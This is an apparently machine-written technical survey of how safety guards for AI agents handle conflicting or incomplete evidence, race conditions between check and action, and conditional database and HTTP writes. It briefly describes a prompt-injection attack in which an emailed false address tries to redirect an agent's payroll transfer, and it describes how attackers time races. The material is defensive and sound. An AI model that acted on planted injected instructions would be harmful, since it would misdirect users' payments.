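Suppose a guard asks three systems whether anyone has refunded an order. A replica of the shop's order database shows no refund. The payment system, which owns the fact, shows a refund of 80 GBP at 14:05. The accounting system doesn't answer. In Belnap's terms, "nobody has refunded this order" has the value "both". Four simple rules could settle it:

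| Rule | Verdict here | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the owner. | Block. | The owner's record is in error, or covers only some kinds of refund. |
| Take the newest answer. | Depends on which time the guard compares. | An old value arrives last, or the systems' clocks disagree. |
| Take the majority. | A tie, one against one. | Several copies repeat the same old value. |
| Take the most cautious answer. | Block. | A mistaken record blocks a valid refund. |

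The newest-answer rule must compare how recent the data are, not when each system replied. Suppose the replica replies at 14:10 with data from 14:02. A guard that compares reply times takes the replica's "not refunded" as the newest answer and allows a second payment. If it compares the data's timestamps instead, it uses the payment system's answer and blocks the second payment.

Those times also show that the two answers needn't conflict. "Not refunded at 14:02" and "refunded at 14:05" can both be true, and the second is enough to block because later events can't change the fact that a refund was made. If the replica's data were current to 14:10, lag couldn't explain the difference. Perhaps the shop's database never received the update, or the payment system lists a refund that later failed. Rereading the same records won't show which, so someone has to reconcile the two systems' records.

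Majority voting assumes that sources make mistakes independently. Replicas of one database don't, because they copy from the same place and can lag together. If the third system were a second replica, the vote would be two to one for paying the customer again. Counting a missing answer from the accounting system as "no refund" would have the same effect.

When a fact is missing or in conflict, a guard must assume the answer that makes the safety condition false. That answer is yes for "has anyone refunded this order?" and no for "was the order delivered?" The guard also needs a rule for sources that do not respond. If the replica and the payment system both showed no refund but another source did not respond, a guard that used only the answers it received would allow the action, and one that treated the missing response as a possible refund would block it.

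Trusting the owner is the best default for a single fact with a clear owner, because the other systems only hold copies of its earlier data. When different systems own parts of the information, as with card refunds and store credit, the guard needs a complete response from each owner.

### Knowing that a log is complete

Runtime verification checks running systems against formal rules by observing the events they produce. Its monitors have long had to work with late, lost and contradictory records. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a monitor's verdict as "true" if the rule holds in every possible run that fits the observations, "false" if it fails in every such run, and "?" otherwise. By this definition, the rule limiting the 80 GBP refund gets the verdict "true", because the refund is within its limit whether or not the item is defective.

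*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) applies Kleene's logic to logs with gaps. In one example rule, a customer who makes a transaction of 2,000 dollars or more must not make another for three days. Suppose a customer makes such a transaction on day 1 and the next message reports one on day 5.

1. At first, the monitor knows nothing about any moment. It represents all of time as a single unknown interval.
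2. The two messages split this interval. Days 1 and 5 now have known events, and the stretch between them stays unknown, so the verdict is unknown as well.
3. If the customer's transactions carry consecutive numbers, and these two are numbers 41 and 42, nothing happened in between. The monitor removes the unknown stretch and finds that the customer kept the rule.
4. If they are numbers 41 and 43, a message is missing. Number 42 may still arrive with a date of day 2, and the monitor would then report a violation.

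Basin and colleagues' logic guarantees that filling in missing information never changes a definite verdict, because each event belongs to a fixed time. The guarantee does not cover a guard that checks whether an order has been refunded but specifies no time, since a refund made after the read is a new event rather than missing information. Their prototype processed hundreds of events per second with messages arriving out of order.

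A monitor can also report which conditions are still unresolved. The method in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) reduces a policy step by step as records arrive, even when the logs are incomplete. It can express real privacy legislation such as HIPAA, the American law on health records. Applied to the refund, it would start with five requirements, remove the four that the records establish, and leave "no earlier refund" as the one the guard still has to check.

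In all these methods, the hard part is proving that something did not happen. One record can show that a refund exists, but showing that none exists takes a complete set of records. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) examines what a monitor needs before it may report "no violation" in a setting where messages can be lost but not forged.

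In their method, each source numbers its own events. If events 7 and 9 arrive but 8 doesn't, event 8 is missing. A lost final event leaves no gap, so each source also regularly sends a short report with the time and the highest number it has used. If the report gives 9 and the monitor holds events 1 to 9, the record is complete up to that time. If the report doesn't arrive before a timeout, the monitor marks the source as unavailable. The monitor reports a violation as soon as the evidence shows one. It reports "no violation" only if every source's record is complete, and otherwise reports "unknown".

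Kekatos and colleagues tested this on four surveillance robots whose plans came from a language model. In some runs they dropped an event or jammed a robot. The monitors should have reported a violation nine times. Checks on single robots gave a false all-clear every time, because each rule concerned several robots together. A central monitor that judged whatever arrived gave three false all-clears, and the new method gave none. Without its event numbers, the new method missed the dropped event, and without its timeout, it missed the jammed robot.

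In a further test, leaving out the short reports reduced the data sent by less than 7% and produced false all-clears at 25 of 72 checks. Sending only the short reports produced no false all-clears, but every verdict was "unknown".

A monitor also needs an up-to-date list of sources. In another test, a robot went quiet either because it had left the group or because someone had jammed it. Assuming that a quiet robot had left gave 24 false all-clears. Assuming that it was still a member gave none, but left 27 verdicts unresolved even though the robot's departure had settled them. Recording arrivals and departures in the same numbered record as other events eliminated both problems. The same problem arises when a shop starts to issue refunds as gift cards. A guard whose list of sources covers only card refunds and store credit will miss a gift-card refund, even if its records from both sources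 are complete.

Finally, a verdict based on complete records applies only up to the time they cover. When Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a relay that held undelivered events, monitors that dated their verdicts to the present gave a false all-clear in all six runs. Monitors that dated each verdict to the last moment for which every source was complete gave sound verdicts with no false all-clears, though the verdicts were slightly old.

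### Waiting for a fact and forbidding an action

A safety check blocks an action whether its condition is false or unknown, but the agent should respond differently in each case. Two guards from 2026 each return separate verdicts for false and unknown conditions.

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, give each proposed call one of three labels. Their guard has a fixed set of rules about what each kind of action requires and changes, and it keeps a record of the facts it has verified in the current session. It decides as follows:

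1. If the call goes beyond the authority that the user's request gives the agent, it is forbidden.
2. If the call is within that authority but some required fact is not in the record, it is waiting. The guard stores the missing requirement, and the agent may propose a limited number of steps to establish it. Each of those steps goes through the same check.
3. If every required fact is in the record, the call is ready and may run.

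In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An attacker emails a false address and claims that it is already verified. An email cannot add a verified fact to the record, so the call waits. Under the rules, a contact lookup can supply the missing fact. The lookup returns Dora's real address, which conflicts with the one in the email, so the guard changes the label to forbidden.

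No attack succeeded against SecureGARD on three prompt-injection benchmarks, but the waiting label contributed little to that and mainly helps the agent finish legitimate tasks. When Xiong and colleagues switched off recovery from missing requirements, the attack success rate stayed the same, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 8.3 percentage points without attacks and 9.8 with them. A trace of 477 attacked runs is further evidence that the label did little to stop attacks. The guard rejected or held back an action that served the attacker in 13 runs. Such actions went ahead in 26, but none of those completed the attack. An earlier step had already altered the tools' output in 421 of the 477 runs.

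The design has two weaknesses when state changes. First, under its update rule, only the agent's own actions remove facts from the record. If a colleague refunds the order, "not refunded" stays in the record and the call stays ready. Second, the design checks only whether requirements are missing from the record, so a requirement known to be false gets the same label as one nobody has checked. Unless the limits on the agent's authority also ruled it out, a refund for an already refunded order would be labeled as waiting, even though no lookup could make it ready.

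Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe E-Ledger in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. It uses four verdicts. The verdict is "execute" when the evidence shows that the action complies with the policy, and "block" when the evidence shows that the action breaks it. The verdict is "query" or "probe" when the evidence is insufficient and the agent must gather more.

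Gao and colleagues also describe a failure that no extra verdict would catch. In a business system, assigning an asset to an employee called Alice changes the asset's priority, but the tool's response doesn't include the change. A later transfer breaks a policy, but the guard's record still holds the old priority, so nothing is missing or in conflict and the condition evaluates to true. E-Ledger looks for such side effects by testing suspected ones in a fresh copy of the environment, and adds the confirmed ones to its rules.

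### The limit of every rule

Suppose a guard receives the same answers at the same times in two situations. In the first, nobody has refunded the order. In the second, a colleague has already refunded it, but the message reporting the refund was lost. No guard can then guarantee safety and still ever allow the refund, as He and Yu prove.

A guard's decision depends only on what it receives and any random numbers it uses. With the same random numbers, it receives the same inputs in both situations, so if it allows the refund in the first, it also allows it in the second and the customer gets paid twice. The guard can rule this out only by blocking the refund in both situations. Randomness doesn't help, because a guard that allows the safe refund 90% of the time also allows the unsafe one 90% of the time.

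The argument applies to every rule in this section, from Kleene's tables to majority votes, and to language models. A better model may use clues that a simpler guard ignores, but then the two situations do not look the same to that model, so the proof does not apply. The proof also assumes that the guard must never be wrong. A shop that can tolerate an occasional double payment may weigh that loss against the harm of blocking valid refunds.

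Kekatos and colleagues prove a related result for monitors with a deadline. If a rule depends on events from at least two sources and messages can disappear, no monitor can avoid false verdicts, never answer "unknown" and always answer on time. They list three assumptions behind the proof, and each points to a way out:

- The evidence comes from several places. If a single payment provider records every refund, one current read of its records settles whether a refund exists at the moment of the read.
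- Messages can take any length of time. If every refund is certain to appear within 30 seconds, 30 seconds of silence show that nobody had made one when the wait began.
- The answer has a deadline. A monitor without one can wait for the missing record.

A shop can also make the refund request safe to repeat instead of changing the evidence available to the guard. If the payment provider refuses any second refund for the same order, the guard can send the request in both situations without distinguishing between them, and the customer receives 80 GBP only once.

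## Changes between the check and the action

A guard can evaluate its condition correctly with complete information and still allow an unsafe action, because the state can change before the commit. Operating-system researchers described this kind of failure in the 1970s. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) worked out the conditions under which it can happen, and these apply to agents with little change.

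### The race in a file system

Their main example is a Unix program that runs with full privileges and saves data to a file for an ordinary user. The program must not write to a file that the user couldn't change without its help, so it makes two requests to the operating system:

1. It asks whether the user may write to the file named /tmp/X, and the answer is yes.
2. It opens the file named /tmp/X and writes the data.

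Between the two requests, the user deletes /tmp/X and links that name to the system's password file. The second request then opens the password file, which the program has the privileges to change. The check was correct for the file that had that name when it ran. Several versions of xterm, a text terminal program, had this flaw.

According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit such a flaw only if the program leaves an interval between the check and the action that depends on it, and someone untrusted can use that interval to change the state the check relied on. Almost every guard leaves an interval, so whether an attacker can exploit the flaw depends largely on who can change that state.

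In the example, a name came to refer to a different object. A program can prevent this by opening the file once and then using a file descriptor, a direct reference that renaming doesn't affect. But a file descriptor doesn't help when the object stays the same and its contents change. Refunds usually go wrong in this second way. The order number still refers to the same order, but someone has since refunded it.

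### Why agents leave longer gaps

In the Unix program, the gap typically lasts milliseconds or less. An agent's gap can last seconds, because its model has to work out what to do after reading some state. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put one reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for web-browsing agents. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between dependent calls to Slack tools. An agent may also make several other calls between reading a fact and acting on it. The proposed action may then wait in a queue or for human review, and during that time someone may revoke an approval it relies on.

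When a guard reads the live systems after the agent has proposed a call, the gap between reading and acting starts again and is usually shorter, because the agent has already finished reasoning. The new gap consists of the guard's time to reach a verdict, any wait for a queue or a person, and the time the call takes to reach the target system. A guard that takes its facts from the transcript does not shorten the gap. If the guard is a language model, it reasons after its reads, which lengthens the gap again. The agent experiments below had no guard that read the live systems, and most of their gaps run from the agent's read to its action.

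### Plans that assume nothing will change

Few researchers have studied the gap between check and action in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 by main subject and puts only two under time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU).

Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, office work and Slack. They dropped the tasks that test prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand, and labelled a task vulnerable if a later call relied on state read by an earlier one and a change in between could make the later call wrong. They labelled 56 of the 66 vulnerable. The label means only that a race is possible, so the figure doesn't show how often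 agents fail. They tried three defences, mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent sees it, to discourage plans that check first and act later. It cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were so explicit that they left little choice of plan. Rewording a request can't remove the gap between the check and the action if the task requires reading a calendar and then booking a slot.

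State integrity monitoring tries to detect the races. GPT-4o uses the tool descriptions to mark every ordered pair of tools in which the first could be a check and the second a use. When the agent is about to complete a marked pair, the monitor stops the call and alerts the user. It caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's correct answers and 14% in the plans the agent actually produced. On those plans, its score for telling vulnerable from safe sequences was 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. The monitor relies only on what the tools do, but whether a particular read matters to a particular write depends on the request and the plan, which the human labellers could see.

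Tool fusing joins a marked pair of tool calls into one function, so the second call follows the first without running the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Because the model can no longer use the first call's result to decide whether to make the second, the function must contain any test that should stop the second call.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a fall from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The only large effect in the study is the shorter gap between the check and the action.

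### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, in which the state does change. It has nine artificial web pages that change on a fixed schedule, plus five cases on real sites such as eBay and Google Sheets. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, and $700 by the time the agent clicks "buy".

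They tested ten open-source agents and sorted the changes into three types:

| Type of change | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent meant to click. | 7 of 10 |
| Data | The price rises above the user's limit. | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it. | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood layout changes act on page elements, such as a button, whereas the other seven click at screen coordinates. If a pop-up appears, the same coordinates point at something new, just as /tmp/X came to name another file. An agent that refers to the button itself either clicks that button or gets an error. But the reference doesn't help when the button is the same and the price has changed, and every agent failed in that case. The changes were scheduled to happen while the agent was planning, so the result shows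 that these agents had no protection but doesn't measure how often they would fail on real pages.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check just before each action. While the model plans, monitors in the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If anything has changed by the time the agent is ready to act, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers tested the check on a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. In ten runs of each case, the check detected every change and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Merely warning the model in its instructions that pages may change made no measurable difference.

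The check treats nearly every change as a reason to stop. Many pages constantly refresh their advertisements, which can block safe actions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often it happens. The monitors also watch only the page, so they miss a new price in the seller's database that the page doesn't yet show.

### Why a shorter gap is not an atomic operation

An operation is atomic if nothing else can take effect partway through it. Lilienthal and Hong call their fused tools atomic, but a fused tool still makes two calls 0.07 seconds apart, and the target system can accept someone else's write between them.

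A shorter gap between the check and the action makes a collision less likely. Suppose that changes which would make a refund unsafe hit each order at random, once an hour on average. With a gap of 1.70 seconds, such a change falls within the gap for about 470 of every million refunds. With a gap of 0.07 seconds, the number is about 19. But these changes are often not random. A customer who complains by both chat and email may set two workers on the same order within seconds of each other, and the risk in even a short gap is then much higher than it would be if the changes were random.

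The browser check leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check of the page and the click. The browser also reports changes to the monitors with a slight delay, so some changes can be missed. Jiang and colleagues calculated an attacker's best chance of hitting the 0.13-second gap. If the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds, and the attacker can only guess when it will end, that chance is 0.13 divided by 5, or 2.6%. In real attempts, they succeeded twice in 1,000 tries with a fixed guess and three times in 1,000 with random guesses. An attack on a single purchase would rarely work, but an attacker who can try thousands of times should expect to succeed.

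Only the system that holds the state can completely close the gap between the check and the action, by testing the condition and making the change with no other write in between. Browsers have no general way to do this for a web page. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent could send an action with a precondition, and the browser would carry out the action only if the precondition still held. This would protect the agent from changes to the page, but not from changes in the seller's database.

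### Whether an agent looks again

An agent could reduce the risk by rereading important facts just before it acts. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *EnvOS*. They built a simulated workplace in which an ordinary update, with no attacker involved, silently changes a value after the agent has seen it. In each run, they checked that the old value had reached the model before the change, since otherwise the agent would have had no stale information.

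In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment that fits the user's calendar and email. The booking site shows a session's location, which then changes when the agent makes its next booking request. In another task, the agent approves an insurance claim. The correct amount is the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit, and the limit changes after the agent has read it. For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, a drop in the limit from $1,000 to $500 reduces the correct amount from $800 to $500.

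The state changed in every run below. Only the information on the screen before the final step differed.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder with a link to the record | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
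| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 reread the policy in all ten insurance runs where it was shown nothing extra, but it followed the reminder's link in only one of 16 clinic runs. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since the insurance task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic task had no similar hint. A guard therefore cannot assume that the agent has checked again, even if the same model does so reliably in another workflow.

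The clinic result is the best supported because it holds up after correcting for the number of tests in the paper. The improvement for Sonnet 5 does not, and the one for Gemini did not reach even its own threshold. The samples are small, and each model ran once per case and condition. The agent also had a limited number of actions, so showing the value may have helped partly by saving clicks. The automatic grading accepted as clean 12 of the 39 corrupted records that Kadu and colleagues had another AI agent devise.

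Still, the result agrees with the other two studies. Rewriting the prompt barely helped in TOCTOU-Bench, and a warning didn't help in DynWeb. These findings favour a guard that blocks a call and returns the current value over one that tells the agent to check again. The new value can become stale as soon as the guard has read it, so the guard must still check the agent's next attempt.

### The same failure in ordinary software

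Human programmers leave these gaps too. *Feral Concurrency Control* (Bailis et al., 2015) examined 67 open-source applications written with Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. Rails encourages programmers to put rules about data in the application instead of the database. To keep usernames unique, for example, the application asks the database whether a name is taken and, if not, saves the new user. Such rules were more than 37 times as common as explicit transactions.

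Rails runs each check and save in one transaction, but it uses the database's default isolation level, which is usually weaker than Serializable. Two requests can therefore both find the same name free and both save it. Bailis and colleagues found no application that had changed the default.

They tested whether a rule can break by taking two operations that each satisfy it alone, applying both, and checking whether the rule still holds. "Every user number is positive" passes, because adding two positive numbers to the table leaves only positive numbers. "Every user number is unique" fails, because both operations may add number 1. The same test works for a guard's conditions. A rule that each refund must be under 100 GBP is safe when two agents act at once, but "nobody has refunded this order yet" is not.

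Of the uses of Rails's built-in rules, 86.9% were safe when requests only added records, but just 36.6% were safe when requests deleted them. In a stress test of the uniqueness rule, the check cut duplicates at least tenfold, but about 700 still got in, all from requests running at the same time. The check let no duplicates through when requests came one by one, so the flaw is easy to miss in testing.

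Language models also write checks that may be open to races. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write database updates that had to respect six rules. When the request didn't mention the rules, none of 60 answers checked anything. When it stated all six, 15 of 60 answers ran a check and raised an error if the check failed. This pattern permits a race unless the code also takes suitable locks or uses Serializable isolation. Only one of the 60 used Serializable isolation with retries. Kalumin and Deshpande judged the code by reading it and did not measure how often it fails. Some guards consist of model-written checks, which may have the same weakness.

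A stale check can also go unnoticed for a long time in a system that experts built and run. On 19 October 2025, many customers could not reach AWS's DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses. One program writes plans that list which addresses to publish. Three independent workers apply the plans, and each checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

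1. The first worker made its check and began to apply its plan, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and a second worker applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first worker, still relying on its original check, wrote its old plan over the new one for the region's main address.
4. The second worker deleted plans much older than its own. These included the old plan that was now in use, so every network address for the service disappeared.

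Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and other AWS services had problems until the following afternoon. Engineers had to repair the records by hand. AWS confirms that the check "was stale by this time". The workers used transactions to write their plans, so no entry was left half-written, but the check was outside those transactions. The clean-up in step 4 also contributed, because it deleted old plans even if one was in use.

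### Accidents and adversaries

In the AWS incident, an ordinary delay happened to coincide with a routine clean-up, with no attacker involved. The risk of such an accident depends on how often the checked fact changes, how much time passes between the check and the action, and whether the same event tends to cause both the action and the change. A guard's operator can estimate all three from past records, and may decide that a rare double refund costs less than preventing it.

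Those estimates fail against an adversary, who can choose when to act and can retry after each miss. Warszawski and Bailis (2017) point out in *ACIDRain* that low traffic hides many such errors in normal use, but an attacker can trigger them deliberately. Years without a double payment are therefore weak evidence that a check is sound. Qiu, Shao and colleagues (2022) list cases in which colliding requests cost companies money: duplicate transfers between Starbucks gift cards, repeated use of a coupon at the delivery company Instacart, and overdrawn wallets that bankrupted the bitcoin business Flexcoin.

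Experiments also differ in whether they force a race or leave its timing to chance, and the two approaches measure different things. DynWeb and EnvOS forced a change between the check and the action, which shows what an agent does when a race occurs. Some researchers also force races on PostgreSQL. A forced race is a fair model of an attacker with perfect timing, but it doesn't show how often races happen by accident.

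Some flaws near a check are not races of this kind. Claude Code could run code from an untrusted folder before the user had accepted a dialog about trusting it, a flaw that Rashidi likens to a TOCTOU failure and that Anthropic has since fixed. The action came before the check, and no fact had to change between them, so rereading would not have helped.

Bishop and Dilger's second condition helps sort the facts a guard relies on by who could choose when they change. A customer can't easily make a carrier withdraw a delivery record, but can ask a second worker for the same refund while the first request is pending. The check that nobody has refunded the order yet therefore needs protection against deliberate timing, even if accidental duplicates are rare. If only managers can edit the refund limit, the main risk is a legitimate change that happens to fall between the check and the refund.

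## Checking again at the moment of writing

A guard can close the gap between its check and the action by using a conditional write. The guard sends a condition along with the change, and the system that stores the state tests the condition as part of the write, applying the change only if the condition is true. For a refund, the request might be to record 80 GBP against an order only if the order's refund total is still zero. If a colleague's refund is recorded first, the total is no longer zero and the payment system refuses the second refund, regardless of how recently the guard read the order.

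### Working without locks

A guard could instead lock the order while the agent works, so that nobody else can change it. But the agent may think for 10 seconds or wait an hour for approval, and the lock would hold up everyone else who needs the record. Optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, lets programs read and work without locks. A write goes ahead only if nothing the program read has changed since. Otherwise the program starts again from the current state. The method is called optimistic because it assumes conflicts are rare enough that occasional restarts delay work less than constant locking would.

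The simplest form of this check is compare-and-swap, which operates on a single value. The program supplies an expected value and a new value. The system stores the new value only if the current value matches the expected one, and no other write can take effect between the comparison and the change. Suppose two agents both read a stock count of 5 and each sell one item. The first agent swaps 5 for 4. The second tries the same swap, but the count is now 4, so the swap fails and the agent has to read the count again. With ordinary writes, both agents would store 4, and one sale would be missing from the count.

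Comparing every field of a record is often impractical, so many systems compare a version token instead.

### Conditions in web requests

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, has version tokens called ETags. According to MDN's *HTTP conditional requests*, a client that wants to change a document can send back the ETag it received in an If-Match header. If the document's ETag has changed by then, the server refuses the change with "412 Precondition Failed".

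Another header, `If-None-Match: *`, makes a write succeed only if nothing exists yet at that address. If a payment system stored each order's refund at a fixed address containing the order number, a guard could send every refund with this header. The server would then reject a second refund for the same order, and the guard wouldn't need a version token.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, gives every object a resourceVersion field that identifies its version in storage (Kubernetes' *API Overview*). An update can include the value the client last saw, and Kubernetes rejects the update with a conflict error if the stored value is different (support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side*).

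Developers can't assume that a server honours If-Match. The HTTP standard requires servers to evaluate the header, but Thomson (2025) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that the requirement applies only to servers that choose to support it. Glenn Strauss added that a server may honour If-Match for some records but ignore it for those without an ETag. A guard could therefore send the header and receive a success message even though the server never checked the condition. Before relying on the header, a developer can send a change to a test record with a wrong ETag and confirm that the server refuses it.

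Clients can also omit the condition by mistake. For this reason, *concurrency control*, an interface standard from the Welsh health service (GIG Cymru), makes the If-Match header compulsory. If an update lacks the header, the server must reject it with the status "428 Precondition Required", so an agent's tool cannot skip the test by accident.

Version tokens can block a write even when the underlying data haven't changed, because If-Match requires the document to be identical byte for byte. A 2024 post on the HTTP working group's mailing list objected to this. According to MDN, some servers change the ETag when they compress a response, although the data are the same.

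Ordinary background work causes the same problem in business systems. *Update Guarantees*, from fulfillmenttools, describes an interface for processing shop orders that requires each update to include the last known version and returns an error if it doesn't match. Background processes can also advance the version without a request from a client, so an agent's valid change to an order could be refused because a routine job had updated the record.

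### Conditions in a database update

An SQL UPDATE statement can test the facts themselves. Suppose an agent looks after a data pipeline that produces snapshots of a dataset. Promoting a snapshot makes it the one that other systems use, and this is safe only if the snapshot has passed validation and nobody has promoted it yet:

```sql
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 42
  AND validation = 'passed'
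  AND promoted = false;
```

The WHERE clause holds the safety condition, and the database evaluates it on the row it is about to change. PostgreSQL's documentation describes what happens at the default isolation level when another program is changing the row at the same time:

1. The agent's statement finds row 42, which still shows that validation passed.
2. Another program has changed the row to "failed" but hasn't committed, so the agent's statement waits.
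3. The other program commits.
4. PostgreSQL evaluates the WHERE clause again on the new version of the row. Validation has failed, so the statement changes nothing.

PostgreSQL doesn't treat this outcome as an error. It returns "UPDATE 0", which means the statement changed no rows, as an example on PostgreSQL's bug list shows. A guard that ignores the count would report to the agent that the promotion had succeeded. The count also doesn't show which part of the condition failed, or whether row 42 exists.

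The second evaluation covers only rows that matched when the statement began. If validation still showed "pending" at that moment and another program was about to commit "passed", the statement would skip the row. Retrying the statement fixes this false block.

### Three tests for one snapshot

A conditional write prevents unsafe actions only if it tests the right thing. ShiftGuard, the test system that Zheng and colleagues built, compares three kinds of guard that run at the write. An epoch guard uses one counter for the whole system to check whether anything has changed since the agent's read. A version guard checks whether the particular record has changed. A condition guard checks whether the safety condition still holds.

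In their main example, an agent reads a snapshot at version 17. It has passed validation, nobody has promoted it, the policy allows promotion and the data are intact. Before the agent's write arrives, one of three changes occurs:

| Change before the write | Version afterwards | Epoch guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation. | 18 | block | block | block |
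| An auditing process updates its own field on the snapshot. | 18 | block | block | allow |
| A monitoring tool writes a note in another table. | 17 | block | allow | allow |

The failed validation is an invalidating change, meaning it makes the safety condition false. The audit update and the monitoring note are benign changes, which leave the condition true. The failed validation and the audit update both raise the version from 17 to 18, so no version guard can distinguish them. The condition guard can, because it checks the validation result and does not check the audit field.

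### How the guards compared

Zheng and colleagues defined sixteen operations of this kind, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, granting an approved role and disabling a former employee's account. Each operation has its own precondition and also requires that the policy allows the action, the record is intact and nobody has already applied the change. The researchers call this list of requirements a contract. They paired every invalidating change with a similar-looking benign one and ran the operations on PostgreSQL 18.1.

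In the main test, the researchers forced each change to land between the guard's check and its write, or just before the write if the guard used a single conditional statement. The proposals came from a script that always chose the correct action for the state the agent had seen. A separate program then judged every write from a log. Each guard faced 3,520 cases:

| Guard | Unsafe writes, of all cases | Benign changes blocked | Safe completions, of all cases |
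|---|---|---|---|
| None, the agent writes directly | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then an unconditional write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The mix of cases determines most of these percentages. Of the 3,520 cases, 1,600 (45.5%) had an invalidating change, 1,600 had a benign change, and 320 had no change. The direct write was unsafe in every invalidating case, so its 45.5% is just the share of such cases that Zheng and colleagues chose. The separate check did no better because the forced change always came after it. The version guard's 80% is the share of benign changes that advanced the record's version, which 1,280 did; the other 320 only added a monitoring note.

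The measure of safe completion counts any valid final state, including one that the other program produced. For example, if the other program has already restarted the failed job, the guard rightly blocks a second restart and the case still counts as a safe completion. This happened in 700 of the invalidating cases for each of the three guards. The 1,920 cases in which the action was still safe give a clearer comparison of the guards. The condition guard allowed the action in all of them, the version guard in 640 and the epoch guard in 320.

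Zheng and colleagues counted no unsafe writes with the condition guard, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Although they wrote the judging program separately from the guard, both use the same list of requirements for the sixteen operations. The result shows that PostgreSQL left no gap between testing the conditions and applying the writes, but the conditions may still have left out something that mattered.

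There were also no unsafe writes with the database's own concurrency controls. Serializable transactions had a safe completion rate of 74.4%, the same as the condition guard, but had to retry every time the other program changed the record. Locking the row before the check and write gave a rate of 89.8%, because the other program had to wait and many actions committed before its change made them unsafe. The guard held this lock only during its own check and write, so other programs didn't have to wait while a model was running.

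The median time was 0.10 milliseconds for the version guard, 0.19 for the condition guard, 0.52 for the row lock and 0.68 for the Serializable transaction, compared with 0.22 for a direct write. The database was on the local machine, and a network would add to these times, but the differences are tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

### When nobody forces the race

Zheng and colleagues also tested changes that arrived at random. Between 1 and 16 programs each made about 20 changes a second to recently created records, while four agents "thought" for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds before each write. In one of the busiest settings, 66.0% of direct writes were unsafe. That setting had 16 programs and a thinking time of 0.3 seconds, and 90% of the changes were invalidating.

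In that setting, a separate check just before the write cut unsafe writes to zero. In its worst setting, 0.2% of writes were unsafe, or one write in 400. The check ran after the agent had finished thinking, so well under a millisecond passed between the check and the write. So for accidental changes to a nearby database, rereading immediately before the write removes nearly all of the risk, and a conditional write removes the rest.

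The separate check would be less reliable with a longer gap or a well-timed attack, and it failed in every invalidating case in the forced test. The condition guard's conditional write allowed no unsafe writes in either test.

The random test also shows that a version guard wrongly blocks more attempts when more of the changes are benign. With 16 programs and 0.3 seconds of thinking, it wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of changes were benign, and 45.5% when 70% were benign. At 70%, the condition guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the epoch guard 3.5%.

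Epoch guards did badly even in a quiet system. With one program making changes and 0.05 seconds of thinking, the record changed during the gap in only 0.2% of attempts, yet the epoch guard wrongly blocked 92.5% because unrelated writes that set up other records kept advancing the counter. A real system with more users would have more unrelated writes.

No figures exist for how often changes to real refund or access records are benign. An operator can estimate this from a record's change history by counting how many updates touched a field that the safety condition uses. If almost all did, a version guard is nearly as good as a condition guard and needs no list of conditions.

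### Where the version number comes from

A version guard compares the current version number with the one the agent saw. The runtime, the software that executes the agent's tool calls, can record the earlier number when it returns the read, or the model can copy that number into its proposal.

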